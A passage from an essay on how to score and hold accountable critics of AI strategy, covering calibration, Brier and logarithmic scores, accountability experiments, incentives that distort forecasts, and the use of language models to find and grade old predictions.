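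*Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends this result to lists of calibration tests. It shows that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass all of them, although for some lists no computer could carry out the method for doing so.

These results depend on a long series of forecasts, an outcome after each one, and a random choice that nobody can predict. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error of such random methods generally shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes at least four times as many forecasts. A critic of AI plans may make only a few scorable claims a year and wait years for the outcomes, so she could hardly use such a method to appear well calibrated. But with so few claims, she also couldn't show that she really was well calibrated.

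Comparing two forecasters on the same questions makes bluffing much harder, as long as one of them knows something. Suppose it rains on half of all days. An informed forecaster can tell days with a 90% chance of rain from days with a 10% chance and forecasts accordingly, while an ignorant one always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the informed forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25. If both were ignorant, any difference in their scores would be luck. This is another reason to ask both the planner and the critic for a probability.

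### Judging the result or the reasoning

An employer or funder who can't wait for outcomes can judge a critic's reasoning instead. This may improve the critic's work, depending on who does the judging. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. This expectation sometimes reduced, sometimes didn't change and sometimes increased bias. Accountability helped most when people knew about it early, as in Tetlock's own experiments, and expected an audience that was well informed, cared about accuracy and had views unknown to them.

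Critics of AI plans usually know what their audience thinks, which may influence what they say. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer to colleagues sometimes favoured information the colleagues would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

Experiments that directly compare process and outcome accountability have had mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that people made better judgments in relatively simple tasks when they had to account for their reasoning instead of their results. There was no such advantage in more complex tasks, which are more like strategy.

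A much larger experiment took place in a US government forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more of Ukraine. The organisers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or an equal mix of the two. Half of the reasoning score came from signs of effort, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations. The tournament measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

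| What forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

Holding people accountable for accuracy worked best, but holding them accountable for their reasoning was probably better than not holding them accountable at all. The second comparison is less certain because the organisers recruited the group with no accountability (the bottom row) separately and gave them no training, although training made no clear difference elsewhere in the tournament.

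The people held accountable for their reasoning also found out how each question turned out, so they could learn from their mistakes. Someone who reviews critiques of an untried treaty can't offer that feedback. An organisation could still combine the two approaches by scoring the critic's forecast of inspection refusals and asking reviewers who have not stated a view on the pause to assess her argument about what governments intend.

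### What scoring can discourage

Suppose a critic warns that a plan has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the planner puts the chance at 0.1%. If the critic is right about the odds, there is still a 95% chance that nothing will happen, in which case she will score worse than the planner. Even if she made 20 independent warnings of this kind, there would be about a 36% chance that no disaster followed any of them. Over many such forecasts, her average Brier score would be 0.0475 and the planner's 0.0499, a difference that few readers would notice. Yet if the disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, officials should act on her estimate rather than the planner's.

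Switching to the logarithmic score helps a little, because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. The critic's average penalty would be 0.20 and the planner's 0.35. But the planner would still look better until the first disaster, which is also a weakness of bets on extinction. A better protection is to record how much harm each warning is about, so that nobody thinks a year without a disaster refutes a 5% risk.

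Deadlines can also make a good warning look bad. The State of AI Report lost a point for predicting the trade war over chips too early, though it had identified something important. A critic who expects a pause to collapse eventually might say nothing if she has to name a year.

Critics who know they are being scored may also stick to claims that are easy to measure. The critic of the pause could build a good record by forecasting inspection refusals and never mention her main worry, which is that one government doesn't intend to comply. She might say even less if she had to demonstrate every failure before warning about it. She could also pad her record with claims that are almost certain to come true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which grades an early scenario of AI progress, guards against this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 as well as its correctness.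 The difficulty rating depends on judgment, and a grader who already knows what happened may underrate how hard it was to foresee.

The prize can also distort forecasts. If only the top few forecasters win money, someone who believes 60% may do better to say 95%, because a bold forecast that comes true will beat many careful ones. Paying everyone in proportion to their scores avoids this but makes the contest less exciting.

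An organisation that wants honest warnings could let critics mark some of their claims as unscored. Readers would know to judge those claims by the argument alone, and each critic's record on her other claims would still be complete.

### Grading by language model

Checking old claims takes a lot of work, which has long been an excuse for not doing it, but language models have made it much easier. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to track and grade tens of thousands of predictions, some of them decades old. Tabarrok, an economist, was surprised to rank first among individuals. He advised readers to treat the numbers with caution because the AI seemed to count some comments on current events as predictions.

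The archive ranks people by a Wilson score, which uses their hit rate and number of predictions to estimate the lowest plausible value of their true hit rate. Someone with nine hits out of ten would score about 60%, and someone with 80 out of 100 about 71%. This reduces the effect of luck in small samples, but it doesn't account for how hard the predictions were, so a critic could climb the ranking by making many safe ones.

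In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how well a model could find and grade predictions. The original report, which graded the predictions of three science-fiction writers, took about eight person-weeks. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by one of those writers, Isaac Asimov, in which human readers had found 14 predictions about technology. The model found ten of the 14 and gave seven of those ten the same grade as the humans did, though people can reasonably disagree about such grades. When Spicer repeated the same request, o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions, while GPT-4o, an older model, found between 6 and 17.

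Today's much better models would probably do better on the same test. But Asimov's predictions were fairly explicit, and Spicer was unsure whether the method would work on implicit ones, which are common in strategy critiques. Better models also can't supply details that the writer left out. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that none of the 141 predictions about AI and law that its team checked by hand came with probabilities, firm deadlines or rules for verifying them. Many were so vague that they could hardly have been wrong.

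Automated graders also make mistakes that readers can't easily see. World Monitor (2026), which publishes forecasts of world events, posted a scorecard of its own accuracy in July. In October it added a warning that an audit had found errors, including outcomes that its system had recorded without reading the data that decided them. A critic who gets a bad grade from such a system should be able to see the exact words that were graded, the evidence and the reason for the grade. The people who run the system should also use a fixed rule to choose whom to grade. One commenter on Spicer's project pointed out that it would be tempting to pick people whose records were likely to look bad, such as Gary Marcus.

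Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so an official could cheaply get a second opinion on any critique that has a date and a clear outcome. AI systems may be less reliable on the rewritten pause critique because it is conditional. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems could also serve cheaply as the second team in reciprocal scoring, but systems trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

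Governments choose when to sign agreements, which makes it hard to tell how signing affects cheating. Alexander describes a way around this. For each of many combinations of circumstances, such as good or bad relations and strong or weak inspections, an AI forecaster could estimate the chance of cheating with and without a signed agreement. Ten circumstances with two options each give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. At least one company already tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

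To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, as often as they like. They could therefore score a prediction that a treaty would collapse even if the players had never signed it. Real governments may behave quite differently from players in a game, but the results could at least show whether forecasters who are good at ordinary questions are also good at judging a policy's effects.
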